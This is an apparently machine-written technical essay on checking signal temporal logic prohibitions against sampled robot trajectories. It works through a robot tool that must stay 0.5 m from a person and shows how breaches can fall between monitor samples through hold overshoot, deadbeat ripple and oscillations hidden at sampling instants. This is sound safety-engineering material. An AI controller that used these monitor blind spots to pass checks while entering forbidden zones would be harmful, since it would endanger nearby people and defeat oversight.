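# Violations between samples when signal temporal logic prohibitions are checked on sampled trajectories

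## Signal temporal logic, sampled trajectories and the clocks of a controlled system

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating which conditions on real-valued signals must hold, and when. A signal is any quantity that varies with time, such as a voltage or the distance between a robot and a wall. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced the language in 2004, and early users checked simulations of analogue circuits with it. It is now also used for vehicles and robots. Many STL requirements are prohibitions of the form "during this interval, never enter that set of states". Such a formula covers every instant of the interval, but the software that checks it usually has measurements from separate instants only. A trajectory (the path of the system's state through time) can therefore pass every check and still break the prohibition between two measurements.

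A robot arm holds a tool beside a person who is standing still. For the next 10 seconds, the tool must never come within 0.5 m of the person. The tool's speed is at most 2 m/s, and its acceleration is at most 40 m/s², about four times that of gravity. A learned controller issues a new command 50 times a second. Separate software reads the distance between the tool and the person 10 times a second and compares it with the 0.5 m limit.

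### From a sentence to a formula

The smallest part of an STL formula is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false at a single instant. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, write predicates as h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the system's state at time t and h is a real-valued function of that state. For the tool, h is the distance to the person in metres, minus 0.5. The predicate is true at 0.7 m, where h is 0.2, and false at 0.4 m, where h is −0.1. It is also true at exactly 0.5 m, where h is 0, so that distance is allowed.

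Signal temporal logic combines predicates with the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). It also has temporal operators, each with a time interval [a, b] measured from the moment of evaluation. "Always" (G) requires a formula to hold at every time in the interval, and "eventually" (F) requires it to hold at some time in the interval. "Until" (U) links two formulas. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) explains "φ until ψ" in plain language as meaning that ψ holds at some time in the interval and φ holds up to that time.

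The rule for the tool is then G[0, 10 s] (h(x) ≥ 0). "Always φ" is equivalent to "not eventually not φ", so a single instant with h below zero makes the formula false.

Operators can also nest. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, start from the requirement that a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value and, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. The response to the trigger is an "always" inside an "eventually", and both are inside an outer "always". Definitions of "φ until ψ" differ slightly. Maler and Ničković allow φ to fail at the starting instant and at the instant when ψ becomes true, while Uzun and Açıkmeşe require it at both. A plain prohibition needs only "always", so this difference doesn't affect the tool.

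### Robustness

In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), Donzé and Maler objected that a Boolean verdict treats a signal just over a threshold the same as one far beyond it, although noise or a small modelling error could reverse only the first verdict. They proposed a number, now called robustness, which reformulates an earlier measure by Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas. The sign of the robustness indicates whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, and its size indicates by how much.

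The recursive definition of robustness starts with the value of h and works outwards through the formula, taking a minimum where everything must hold and a maximum where one instance is enough. In the table, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t.

| Formula | True at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) is zero or more | h(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ, t) |
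| φ ∧ ψ | both are true | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one is true | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a, b] φ | φ is true at every t′ from t + a to t + b | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
| F[a, b] φ | φ is true at some t′ from t + a to t + b | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those t′ |
| φ U[a, b] ψ | ψ is true at some t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t to t′ | the maximum over t′ of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, ·) from t to t′ |

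The tool reduces all this to one number, the robustness, which is the closest approach during the 10 seconds minus 0.5 m. If the closest approach is 0.58 m, the robustness is 0.08. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on the monitoring library of that name, gives a similar example with two responses of an ordinary feedback controller, whose output must always stay at or below 1.1. The response that peaks just under 1.1 has robustness +0.048, and the one that overshoots it has robustness −0.198.

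Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, state two theorems that justify the robustness value. The first is that positive robustness implies that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and negative robustness implies that it does not. A value of exactly zero is not enough to determine whether it does. The second is that if a signal satisfies the formula with robustness r, all signals that differ from it by less than r at every instant also satisfy the formula. With r = 0.08, a second run of the tool is also legal if its distance from the person always differs from the first run's by less than 8 cm. The bound must hold at every instant because two runs that agree closely at a few chosen instants may be far apart in between.

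### Policies, monitors and shields

A policy is a function from observations to actions. A learned policy is typically a neural network whose weights are set by training. In reinforcement learning, the robot (or a simulation of it) tries actions and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. If the actions are continuous, the policy outputs a list of real numbers, such as target joint angles, rather than choosing from a fixed set of actions.

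The robots in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) run on policies of this sort. A network with three hidden layers takes in the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, and its own previous action. Its outputs become target positions for the joints (15 on the largest robot). During training, the software draws each action at random from a normal distribution centred on the network's output. After training, it uses the output itself. Such a network contains no explicit distance limit, so the limit has to come in through the training signal or a component outside the network.

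One such component is a monitor, software that takes a formula and a signal and computes a verdict or a robustness value. Formal verification tries to prove something about all the behaviours a system could produce, so it needs a model of the system. A monitor needs only the behaviour it is checking, as Donzé and colleagues point out, which suits a black-box system. However, a monitor can catch faults but cannot certify that a system has none.

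An online monitor works while the samples are still arriving. *mstlo* (2026), which presents another monitoring library, defines a formula's temporal depth as the furthest into the future that its evaluation can reach. A monitor has to wait that long to give a standard verdict. For the tool the depth is 10 seconds, and for Maler and Ničković's circuit rule each trigger needs up to 900 time units (600 plus 300). A monitor can tell that a prohibition has failed sooner than it can tell that one has passed, though, because the first sample with h below zero shows a violation and later samples cannot raise a minimum. The library can also output a robustness interval that narrows with each new sample.

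A monitor leaves the motion alone, while a shield blocks or corrects a policy's action when that action could lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, and a shield placed after the policy replaces only the unsafe actions. In both positions, the shield should interfere as little as possible, but it has to act early. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff must begin to brake long before it reaches the edge. The paper models the agent and its environment as advancing in discrete steps, so it leaves out the motion that a robot arm makes between steps.

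### Four clocks

The phrase "50 Hz control" is ambiguous. *Physical AI* (2026), a textbook-length survey, recommends that anyone recording robot data distinguish the rates of sensor sampling, model decisions, action updates and low-level servo control, and log when each command left the computer, when it arrived and when it took effect. When a prohibition is checked on a sampled trajectory, the clocks to distinguish are those of the policy's updates, the actuator's hold, the monitor's sampling and, in training, the simulator's integration steps.

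Several of these clocks appear in an experiment by Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues (2018), described in *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot*, which trained a policy on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. The arm's controller sent a status packet every 8 ms and accepted commands on the same clock. The policy computed a new action every 40 ms, and a separate thread kept sending the old command in between. Another loop checked the workspace boundaries and ran faster than the policy.

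A policy that runs on a small network can easily update at 50 Hz, but the large vision-language-action models that now drive many robots are too slow. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) measured 117 to 396 ms per inference for four such models on a desktop graphics card, or 2.5 to 8.5 decisions a second, and up to 2.6 seconds on a chip of the kind robots carry. Robots compensate by using action chunks, which are series of future targets that the policy computes from one observation. The robot executes one chunk while the policy prepares the next. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) puts typical chunks at 0.5 to 2 seconds, with targets at 10 to 50 Hz. New observations do not affect the part of a chunk that the robot is executing, so a robot that receives 50 targets a second is acting on fewer than 50 new decisions a second. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) gives a milder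 case, in which the joints receive a target every 20 ms and the model π0 needs 76 ms to generate its actions.

The actuator's hold determines the input between one command and the next. It is usually a zero-order hold, which keeps the input constant. If the policy outputs the command u_k at time t_k, then u(t) = u_k from t_k until t_{k+1}. The UR5's repeated commands are a zero-order hold in practice. The motion can still change while the command is constant. If the tool's command is an acceleration, holding 40 m/s² for one policy period of 20 ms changes the tool's speed by 0.8 m/s and leaves it 8 mm from where it would have coasted. The length of the hold can also vary. In *TARC* (2025), the policy outputs a duration with each action, up to a maximum that the designer sets, and the robot runs open-loop (without feedback from the policy) for that long.

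The check covers only the instants the monitor samples. The key quantity is the sampling step Δ, the longest time between two consecutive samples, which can be longer than the nominal rate implies. Mahmood and colleagues timed 10,000 of the UR5's packets at the receiving computer. The gaps between packets were 7.8 to 8.6 ms over a cable and 0.2 to 127 ms over Wi-Fi, although the arm was still sending every 8 ms. These delays would not affect an offline check of the full log, but a shield receiving the data over Wi-Fi could go 127 ms without a new reading. The monitor beside the person samples evenly at 10 Hz, so its Δ is 0.1 s.

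A simulator adds the integration step, or physics step, the increment of time by which it advances the equations of motion. Designers set it separately from the control rate, according to the documentation of Isaac Lab, a robot-learning framework that runs on top of the simulator Isaac Sim. In *Agentic Robot Creation*, three of the four robots use physics steps of 5 ms, four to each policy update, and the other uses 2 ms steps, ten to each update. The source code of mjlab, a simulation library for robot learning, applies one action through all the physics steps of an update, ten in its own 50 Hz example. It computes the reward and tests whether to end the episode only after the last step, so neither computation runs on the nine states in between. According to a comment in the code, these tests use body positions that are one physics step old, which would be an error of 4 mm for a tool moving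 at 2 m/s. At 50 Hz, a prohibition that enters training as a condition for ending the episode therefore has a sampling step of 20 ms, however small the physics step is.

### A breach between two samples

The monitor beside the person takes 101 samples in 10 seconds, counting both ends. Suppose the tool is heading straight for the person at 2 m/s and is 0.52 m away when the monitor samples at 3.0 s. At that instant the policy commands 40 m/s² away from the person, and it repeats the command for five updates. The tool slows, stops at 0.47 m after 0.05 s and reverses. At the next sample, at 3.1 s, it is back at 0.52 m and retreating at 2 m/s. It has stayed within the speed and acceleration limits but has spent about 77 ms inside the forbidden distance, during which the policy updated four times. If it keeps clear for the rest of the 10 seconds, all 101 samples are legal. The smallest h among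 the samples is +0.02, but the smallest h on the trajectory is −0.03. Uzun and Açıkmeşe state that, for every "always" formula, satisfaction at the grid points does not rule out a violation between them.

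## How the same formula is read in continuous time and on samples

The tool's robustness is −0.03 over its whole trajectory and +0.02 over its 101 samples. Both numbers are correct because robustness has two definitions for the same formula. The continuous-time definition takes minima and maxima over every instant in an interval, while the sampled definition takes them only over the instants for which the monitor has a value.

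Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, define the sampled reading with a set Ω(a, b). It contains every sample number k whose time t_k lies between a and b, ends included. Writing ρ_s for the sampled robustness, the temporal operators at sample k become:

- **Always:** ρ_s(G[a, b] φ, k) is the minimum of ρ_s(φ, j) over all j in Ω(t_k + a, t_k + b).
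- **Eventually:** ρ_s(F[a, b] φ, k) is the maximum over the same set.
- **Until:** ρ_s(φ U[a, b] ψ, k) is the maximum over j in that set of the smaller of ρ_s(ψ, j) and the minimum of ρ_s(φ, i) over i in Ω(t_k, t_j).

A predicate still has the value h(x(t_k)), and "not", "and" and "or" work as before. For the tool, Ω(0, 10) is the set of numbers from 0 to 100.

### The direction of the error

For "always" over a plain predicate, the sampled robustness can be too high but never too low. The sample times in a window are a subset of all the times in it, so the lowest value of h among the samples cannot be below the lowest value in the window. "Eventually" uses the maximum instead of the minimum, so its sampled robustness over a plain predicate can be too low but never too high. In both cases, the sampled and continuous-time robustness are equal if a sample falls at the extreme value.

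"Until" contains both a maximum and a minimum, so its value on samples can be higher or lower than its value in continuous time. The same is true of a formula that puts "eventually" inside "always". In the examples below, samples arrive once a second, and the lamp's h is 1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off.

| Formula | Signal | Continuous-time robustness | Sampled robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
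| G[0, 2] (h ≥ 0) | h is 1 at every sample but dips to −1 at 0.5 s | −1 | 1 |
| F[0, 2] (h ≥ 0) | h is −1 at every sample but peaks at 1 at 0.5 s | 1 | −1 |
| φ U[0, 2] ψ | φ is 1 at every sample but dips to −1 at 0.5 s; ψ is −1 until 1.5 s, then 1 | −1 | 1 |
| φ U[0, 2] ψ | φ is always 1; ψ is −1 at every sample but peaks at 1 at 0.5 s | 1 | −1 |
| G[0, 1] F[2, 5] (lamp on) | the lamp is on until 2 s, off until 6 s, then on again | −1 | 1 |
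| G[0, 1] F[2, 5] (lamp on) | the lamp flashes only at 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 s | 1 | −1 |

The lamp examples follow two in Furia and Rossi's *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2010). In the example with the long dark period, the monitor evaluates the inner formula at 0 s and 1 s. The window for 0 s runs from 2 to 5 s and includes the moment just before the lamp goes off. The window for 1 s runs from 3 to 6 s and includes the moment it comes back on. The monitor never evaluates the formula at 0.5 s, where the lamp is off for the whole window from 2.5 to 5.5 s.

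In a longer formula, every "not" can be moved inwards until it applies only to predicates, which turns "not eventually" into "always not". If the only temporal operator left is then "always", the sampled robustness can only be too high, and if it is "eventually", the sampled robustness can only be too low. This follows by induction, since raising the inputs of a minimum or a maximum never lowers the result. A prohibition belongs to the "always" group, so if the measurements are accurate, any violation the monitor reports is real, but a pass may be false.

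Some methods add a second error in the same direction. Lindemann and Dimarogonas replace the minimum in "always" with an average over the samples, because this lets a controller optimise the robustness much faster. An average is never below the minimum, so it can be positive even when one sample is illegal. They add separate constraints to their controller to make up for this.

### Windows without samples

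Sample timing alone can cause errors. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) present software for training neural networks against STL formulas. They evaluate formulas only at sampled times, and they point out that the choice of those times can make a formula true or false for the same underlying signal. Their illustration has samples at 0, 0.4, 2.8, 5, 8 and 9.4 seconds, none of which falls in the interval [1, 2]. Under their definition, an "always during [1, 2]" formula would therefore be vacuously true and an "eventually during [1, 2]" formula would be false, whatever the signal did. The robustness of the "always" formula would be the minimum of an empty set, which is infinite by the usual convention.

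The paper also gives a recursive algorithm that is meant to be equivalent to this definition, but as printed it returns the opposite verdict. It steps from sample to sample and subtracts the elapsed time from the window, so at 0.4 s the window has become [0.6, 1.6]. The next sample is 2.4 s later, past the end of the window, so the algorithm stops and requires the window to be open already. The window doesn't open for another 0.6 s, so the result is false. The corresponding robustness is −0.6 or lower, where the 0.6 is in seconds even though h may be in metres. For a prohibition, false is the more cautious answer, but a user would need to know that here it means "no data" rather than "too close".

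Chevallier and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify that the sign of their robustness value matches their Boolean verdict. Both are computed from samples, so the proof doesn't rule out a violation between samples.

Missing data can leave a window with no samples even when the nominal sampling rate is high. The longest gap that Mahmood and colleagues recorded over Wi-Fi was 127 ms, which could contain an entire 100 ms window.

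The ends of a window that contains samples can also fall between them. Furia and Rossi consider a formula that must hold for the next 2 time units, with samples every 0.3. The window is 6⅔ sampling periods long, so the last sample inside it comes at 1.8, which leaves the final 0.2 unchecked.

*Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) rounds both ends of an interval down to a whole number of sampling periods. With samples every 0.3 s, the interval [1, 2] then covers the samples from 0.9 to 1.8 s. A signal that was illegal at 0.9 s but legal from 1 s onwards would fail the check, although it satisfies the formula in continuous time. A sampled "always" is therefore guaranteed to give no false alarms only if the monitor leaves out samples from outside the interval, as Lindemann and Dimarogonas do.

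### Steps and straight lines

Many monitors avoid empty windows by filling in the signal between samples. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) lists steps and straight lines as common ways to do this and warns that monitoring procedures are sensitive to the choice.

With step interpolation, the signal keeps each sampled value until the next sample arrives. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) reconstructs simulation output this way. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) builds this assumption into its definition of a signal, which is a function made up of finitely many constant pieces. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) uses straight lines instead. It proves that, for piecewise-linear signals, its monitor gives the correct value at every instant where that value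 exists, including between samples. A robot's motion is seldom exactly piecewise linear, so the proof covers the reconstructed signal rather than the motion itself.

A monitor that fills in the values of h between samples with steps or straight lines cannot detect a breach of a plain prohibition that occurs only between samples. Steps add no new values, and a straight line between two values never falls below the smaller one.

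Drawing a line between sampled positions can reveal breaches that the sampled distances miss. If the tool flies past the person in a straight line at 2 m/s, it can be 0.505 m away at two consecutive samples, taken 0.1 s and 0.2 m apart. Halfway between them it is √(0.505² − 0.1²) = 0.495 m away, which is closer than allowed. A monitor that computes the distance along the line between the two positions will find this breach. The monitor beside the person receives only the distances, 0.505 m both times, and reports a pass. Positions would not have revealed the earlier breach, in which the tool came in to 0.47 m and went back, because both samples were at the same point, 0.52 m away, and the line between them has no length.

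Waga, André and Hasuo (2021), in *Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems*, describe both kinds of interpolation as heuristic. They argue that many trajectories can produce the same log, so a log alone cannot rule out a violation of a safety rule unless the rule concerns only the sampling instants. In their example, two vehicles drive close together and report their positions to a server every 10 seconds. The log shows no contact at 0, 10 or 20 seconds, but it does not show whether the vehicles touched in between.

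Their monitor considers all the trajectories that fit both the log and a "bounding model" of the vehicles. The model is a set of driving modes, each with a range of possible speeds, such as 7.5 to 8.5 m/s. Between 0 and 10 seconds, the positions that the two vehicles could have occupied do not overlap, so the vehicles cannot have touched. Between 10 and 20 seconds the positions do overlap, and the monitor raises an alert. The alert may be false, but the absence of an alert proves safety, provided the model allows everything the vehicles can do. The model can be fairly crude, because each new sample resets the accumulated uncertainty. The general problem is undecidable, so the algorithms may not finish on some inputs.

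### Sampling invariance

Furia and Rossi use a different kind of prior knowledge, a limit on how quickly truth values can change. They work in metric temporal logic (MTL), which has timed operators like those of STL but applies them to propositions that are either true or false, such as "the distance is at least 0.5 m" for the tool. One reason to move to samples is that MTL is undecidable in general over continuous time but decidable over discrete time.

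Their main theorem concerns "flat" formulas, in which no temporal operator contains another. The prohibition on the tool is flat. Furia and Rossi also require a formula to hold at every instant, which puts an implicit "always" around it, so "whenever the trigger rises, the signal drops within 600 time units" is also flat. Maler and Ničković's full circuit rule isn't, because it has an "always" inside the "eventually".

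The condition on the signal is called non-Berkeleyness. A behaviour is non-Berkeley for δ if every maximal stretch of time over which all the truth values stay constant contains a closed interval of length δ. Here δ is also the sampling period. If the condition holds, the theorem connects the two readings in both directions:

- If the continuous behaviour satisfies a flat formula, its samples satisfy an adapted version of the formula.
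- If the samples satisfy a flat formula, every non-Berkeley behaviour that could have produced them satisfies an adapted version.

The adaptation converts the formula's time intervals between seconds and sample counts and rounds or shifts their endpoints, but leaves the rest almost unchanged.

This works for a prohibition because, under the condition, every illegal stretch lasts at least δ, and any closed interval of length δ contains a sample. The tool's 77 ms breach can fall between samples at 10 Hz only because the trajectory does not meet the condition for δ = 100 ms. With samples every 50 ms, at least one would have fallen inside the breach.

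Samples cannot confirm that the condition holds, and limits on speed and acceleration do not imply it. If the tool dips 1 mm inside the forbidden distance while reversing at 40 m/s², it violates the prohibition for only about 14 ms. A shallower dip is even shorter, so no sampling rate can guarantee that every such violation contains a sample.

A nested formula can be true in continuous time and false on samples even when the condition holds. Furia and Rossi's example is "at some time, p stays true for a whole sampling period". Suppose p is true for one and a half periods, and only one sample falls in that time. The formula is true in continuous time, but its sampled version requires p to be true at two neighbouring samples, so it is false. The proposition p changes slowly enough, but the inner formula "p stays true for a whole period from now" is true for only half a period. Replacing the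 inner formula with a new proposition doesn't help, because that proposition changes too fast. However, operators without time limits can be nested, and the result still carries over from continuous time to samples.

### Ticks and slices

Roop and colleagues assume much more about the signal to verify STL formulas automatically. They divide time into ticks of equal length and assume that the signal's value does not change within a tick, which they call the Signal Invariance Hypothesis. They prove that, under this hypothesis, an STL formula is true at time t exactly when its discrete counterpart is true at the tick containing t. They then translate the discrete formula for SPIN, a program that searches all the states of a finite model for violations.

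Their largest example is a heart model with 33 nodes and 1 ms ticks. One rule requires the ventricles to activate between 180 and 240 ms after the atria. When the atria activate at 625 ms, SPIN only has to check ticks 805 to 865 for ventricular activation, which occurs at about 835. The healthy model satisfied the rule, and models with any of three conduction blocks violated it. Checking the healthy model took 66 seconds.

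The hypothesis is true by construction for a program that outputs one value per tick, such as a traffic-light controller. It is also true for a command under a zero-order hold if the ticks coincide with the updates, so a rule such as "never command more than 40 m/s²" needs only one check per policy update. It is false for the tool's position, which can change by 20 cm between the monitor's samples. Roop and colleagues list violations between samples among the problems of discrete sampling. In their abstract, they call the hypothesis necessary and sufficient for the two readings to agree, but the readings can agree on a particular formula and signal without it. For example, both readings of the prohibition are true for a tool that moves constantly but stays between 1 and 2 m from the person.

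They also suggest that sampling at the Nyquist rate (at least twice the highest frequency in the signal) or faster can uphold the hypothesis, so that checks at the ticks miss no relevant change. This does not follow, because sampling above the Nyquist rate makes it possible to reconstruct a signal from all its samples, but the samples need not include its peaks. For example, a sine wave with a peak of 1 in every cycle breaks a rule that it must never exceed 0.8. Four samples per cycle, at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, give only the values 0.71 and −0.71, so the check finds no violation. With κ evenly spaced samples per cycle, the highest sample can be as low as cos(π/κ), which is still only 0.95 for ten samples.

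Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025), in *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems*, record what was true during each slice of time instead of at separate instants. For every proposition, a slice gets one of four labels:

| Label | The proposition is true |
|---|---|
| A | throughout the slice |
| Z | at the start, then false to the end |
| E | at the end, after being false from the start |
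| N | at no time in the slice |

Their method uses these labels to work out what happened to larger formulas in linear temporal logic, which has "always" and "until" but no time limits. It can then check a model of a continuous system against such a formula.

The labels don't cover a proposition that is true at both ends of a slice but not throughout, or one that is true somewhere in the middle but at neither end. Pruekprasert and Eberhart exclude both cases by assuming that a trajectory never crosses the border of the same region twice within one slice. They say that if these cases were allowed, the labels of larger formulas would no longer follow from those of the propositions, and that it is unclear how to build a sound translation. The tool's breach is one of the excluded cases, since "the distance is at least 0.5 m" is true at 3.0 and 3.1 s but not at every moment in between.

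Under the assumption, the values at the two ends of a slice determine its label. The assumption, rather than the labels, therefore protects against violations between samples. Pruekprasert and Eberhart suggest proving the assumption with a function of the state that keeps decreasing once the trajectory has left a region, so that the trajectory cannot return before the slice ends.

### Which reading states the norm

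Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues (2017) report the view that continuous time is the most suitable basis for real-time properties, because it captures how a system's state evolves. They note that existing tools such as Uppaal, a program for verifying timed systems, work with sequences of time-stamped events instead. Ferrère, Maler and Ničković (2019), in *Mixed-time signal temporal logic*, present a single language with a continuous-time part for physical components and a discrete-time part for digital ones. This division suits the robot. A rule about its commands can refer to the policy's updates, but a rule about the distance to a person is about the motion, including the motion between samples.

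Some short breaches may still be tolerable, depending on the harm. The peak force in a collision can be over in milliseconds, and a much shorter laser pulse can damage an eye. For such harms, the right formula is the plain "always", read in continuous time. Other harms take time to develop. A finger can pass quickly through a candle flame without injury, but will burn if it stays there.

When a violation causes harm only if it lasts, a designer can write the tolerated duration into the formula. "Never too close for longer than 20 ms" becomes G[0, 10 s] F[0, 20 ms] (h ≥ 0). At every instant in the 10 seconds, the distance must be legal then or at some point in the next 20 ms. If h varies continuously, the formula is false exactly when an illegal stretch that starts within the 10 seconds lasts longer than 20 ms.

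This formula doesn't limit how deep a breach goes or how often breaches recur. The tool's acceleration limit happens to keep a head-on breach of 20 ms to a depth of 2 mm, but a laser's power has no comparable inertia. If h is negative whenever a laser is on, the formula also allows the laser to run for 19 ms, switch off for 1 ms and start again, so that it is on 95% of the time. A designer can limit the depth by adding a second prohibition with a looser threshold but no tolerance, such as "never closer than 0.49 m".

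Repeated breaches call for a limit on their total time. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator, C, which takes a required duration and a window. It is true if a condition holds for at least that duration in total, even with interruptions. In the paper's example, the signal must exceed 1 for at least 4 time units in the window [2, 8]. A signal that does so at six time points passes, and one that does so at two fails. To limit illegal time to 20 ms in any second, a designer could require the distance to be legal for at least 980 ms of every one-second window. However, the operator counts samples, so it does not register a breach that falls between two of them.

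A monitor that checks the plain prohibition every 20 ms can miss only breaches shorter than 20 ms, but whether it detects one of these depends on when the breach happens. If the timing is random, the monitor catches half of all 10 ms breaches.

The tolerant formula also needs fast sampling. At 10 Hz, each 20 ms window contains only one sample, so the sampled check gives the same result as the plain prohibition. It rejects a 5 ms breach that coincides with a sample, although the formula permits that breach in continuous time, and accepts the tool's 77 ms breach, which the formula forbids. With samples every 5 ms, each window contains five samples, so the formula fails only if five in a row are illegal, and breaches of up to 25 ms can still pass.

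## How a forbidden transient arises between samples, and why a learned policy may settle on one

At 2 m/s, the tool moves 20 cm between samples taken at 10 Hz. If the forbidden region were a strip 5 cm wide, the tool could be on one side at one sample and on the other side at the next. Programmers of physics simulations call this tunnelling, because a fast object appears to pass through a thin wall when the program tests for contact only once per step. The tool would cross the strip in 25 ms, so a monitor that samples every 100 ms would detect one crossing in four if the crossings were randomly timed.

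The region around the person is much wider, a disc of radius 0.5 m when seen from above, which limits tunnelling. A straight path at 2 m/s can cross the disc between two samples only near its edge, as in the earlier fly-past, and goes at most 1 cm inside. The breach at 3.0 s was deeper because the tool reversed between the samples.

### Overshoot during a hold

The tool in that breach braked one policy update too late. Suppose it had been coasting towards the person at 2 m/s and was 0.56 m away at 2.98 s. Stopping from 2 m/s at 40 m/s² takes 2²/(2 × 40) = 0.05 m, so full braking at that point would have stopped it at 0.51 m and avoided the breach. Instead, the policy commanded no acceleration, and the zero-order hold kept that command for 20 ms. By 3.0 s the tool was 0.52 m away, and the breach was unavoidable because full braking could only stop it at 0.47 m.

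Components built for safety have the same problem. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study filters that use a control barrier function, a function of the state whose rate of decrease a controller limits so that the state never leaves a safe set. The filter receives the policy's command and replaces it with the closest command u that satisfies

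ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Far inside the safe set h may fall quickly, but at the boundary, where h is 0, it may not fall at all. The guarantee assumes that the filter recomputes u continuously. In practice, the filter computes u once and the actuator holds it until the next update, so only the instant of the computation has a guarantee.

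In some states the condition places no limit on the command. In one experiment, a small quadrotor moved only vertically, and its safe set covered heights from about 0.25 to 2 m and vertical speeds up to 0.5 m/s. Thrust changes the speed only gradually, and when the speed is zero, h is momentarily insensitive to changes in speed. Every thrust therefore satisfies the condition at that instant, and the filter passes on the policy's command unchanged for the whole hold.

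Brunke and colleagues gave the filter, which updated every 0.167 s, a constant command slightly below hovering thrust. Its output switched rapidly, ranging from 14% of the vehicle's weight below hovering thrust to 37% above it, and the quadrotor left the safe set. A simulation of a similar system also left its safe set, even with updates only 1 ms apart. A filter that switched to a known safe controller near zero speed prevented both breaches. These experiments show that holding the filter's output between updates can drive a system out of its safe set, but they used a fixed command rather than a trained policy, and nothing confined the breaches to the time between two updates.

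### Ripple between samples

A controller can also reach its target exactly at every sample and miss it in between. *Module 6*, from a digital control course at the University of California, Santa Barbara, demonstrates this on a system whose command is an acceleration and whose output is a position, such as a satellite. The controller samples the position once a second and holds each command until the next sample. It is a deadbeat controller, which brings the output to the target within a fixed number of samples (here, one) and keeps it there at every later sample.

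If the target changes from 0 to 1, the position is 1 at the next sample and at every sample after that. However, the equations in the notes give commands of 2, −4, 4, −4 and so on, so after the first second the position rises to 1.5 between one pair of samples, falls to 0.5 between the next, and keeps oscillating this way.

A cancellation between the system and the controller causes this. In sampled form, with z standing for a shift of one sample, the system is (z + 1)/(2(z − 1)²) and the controller is 2(z − 1)/(z + 1). The factor z + 1 cancels in their product, so it doesn't affect the sampled position, but in the controller it produces a command that changes sign at every step and never dies away. The design specified only the sampled response, and as UCSB puts it, "we get what we ask for, not necessarily what we want". A monitor that also checked the commands would detect the alternation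 immediately.

### Oscillations that vanish at the samples

In the deadbeat example, the controller causes the oscillation, but some systems oscillate by themselves. Jury (1957), in *Hidden oscillations in sampled-data control systems*, traced oscillations between sampling instants to systems whose impulse response oscillates. The z-transform method, which describes a signal by its sampled values, fails if the sampling period is at least half the period of the oscillation.

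Suppose the robot arm vibrates at 5 Hz, so that the tool's distance from the person is 0.52 + 0.03 sin(10πt) metres. The period is 0.2 s, twice the sampling step, and the sine is zero at every sample. The sampled distance is therefore 0.52 m all 101 times, but the tool comes in to 0.49 m five times a second. The tool stays within its speed and acceleration limits throughout.

In the early 1960s, Rudolf Kalman, Yu-Chi Ho and Kumpati Narendra gave a general condition for avoiding such cases. A system is observable if its outputs over some period are enough to determine its state. A linear system has eigenvalues λ, complex numbers whose imaginary parts are the angular frequencies of its natural motions. Sampling with period T preserves observability if (λ_p − λ_q)T is never a non-zero integer multiple of 2πi for any two eigenvalues. The vibrating arm has eigenvalues 10πi and −10πi. Their difference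 times 0.1 s is exactly 2πi, so the condition fails.

This kind of coincidence is fragile. If the arm vibrated at 4.9 Hz instead, the monitor would receive an illegal sample after 1.2 s. Deadbeat ripple is more persistent because the commands and the samples follow the same clock. Observability also offers limited protection. It means that someone with a model of the system could reconstruct the motion from the samples, but the monitor beside the person only compares each sampled distance with 0.5 m.

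### A dip of 5 cm between two legal samples

The tool can produce the same ripple as the satellite. Suppose it repeats the manoeuvre from the breach at 3.0 s, approaching at 2 m/s and braking at 40 m/s², but starts 1 cm further out, at h = 0.03 m. After s seconds, h = 0.03 − 2s + 20s².

| Time after the first sample | h in metres | Who receives this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.030 | policy and monitor |
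| 20 ms | −0.002 | policy |
| 40 ms | −0.018 | policy |
| 50 ms | −0.020 | neither |
| 60 ms | −0.018 | policy |
| 80 ms | −0.002 | policy |
| 100 ms | 0.030 | policy and monitor |

Both samples have h = 0.03 m, but between them h falls to −0.02 m and is negative for 63 ms. The depth of such a dip grows with the available acceleration and with the square of the time between samples.

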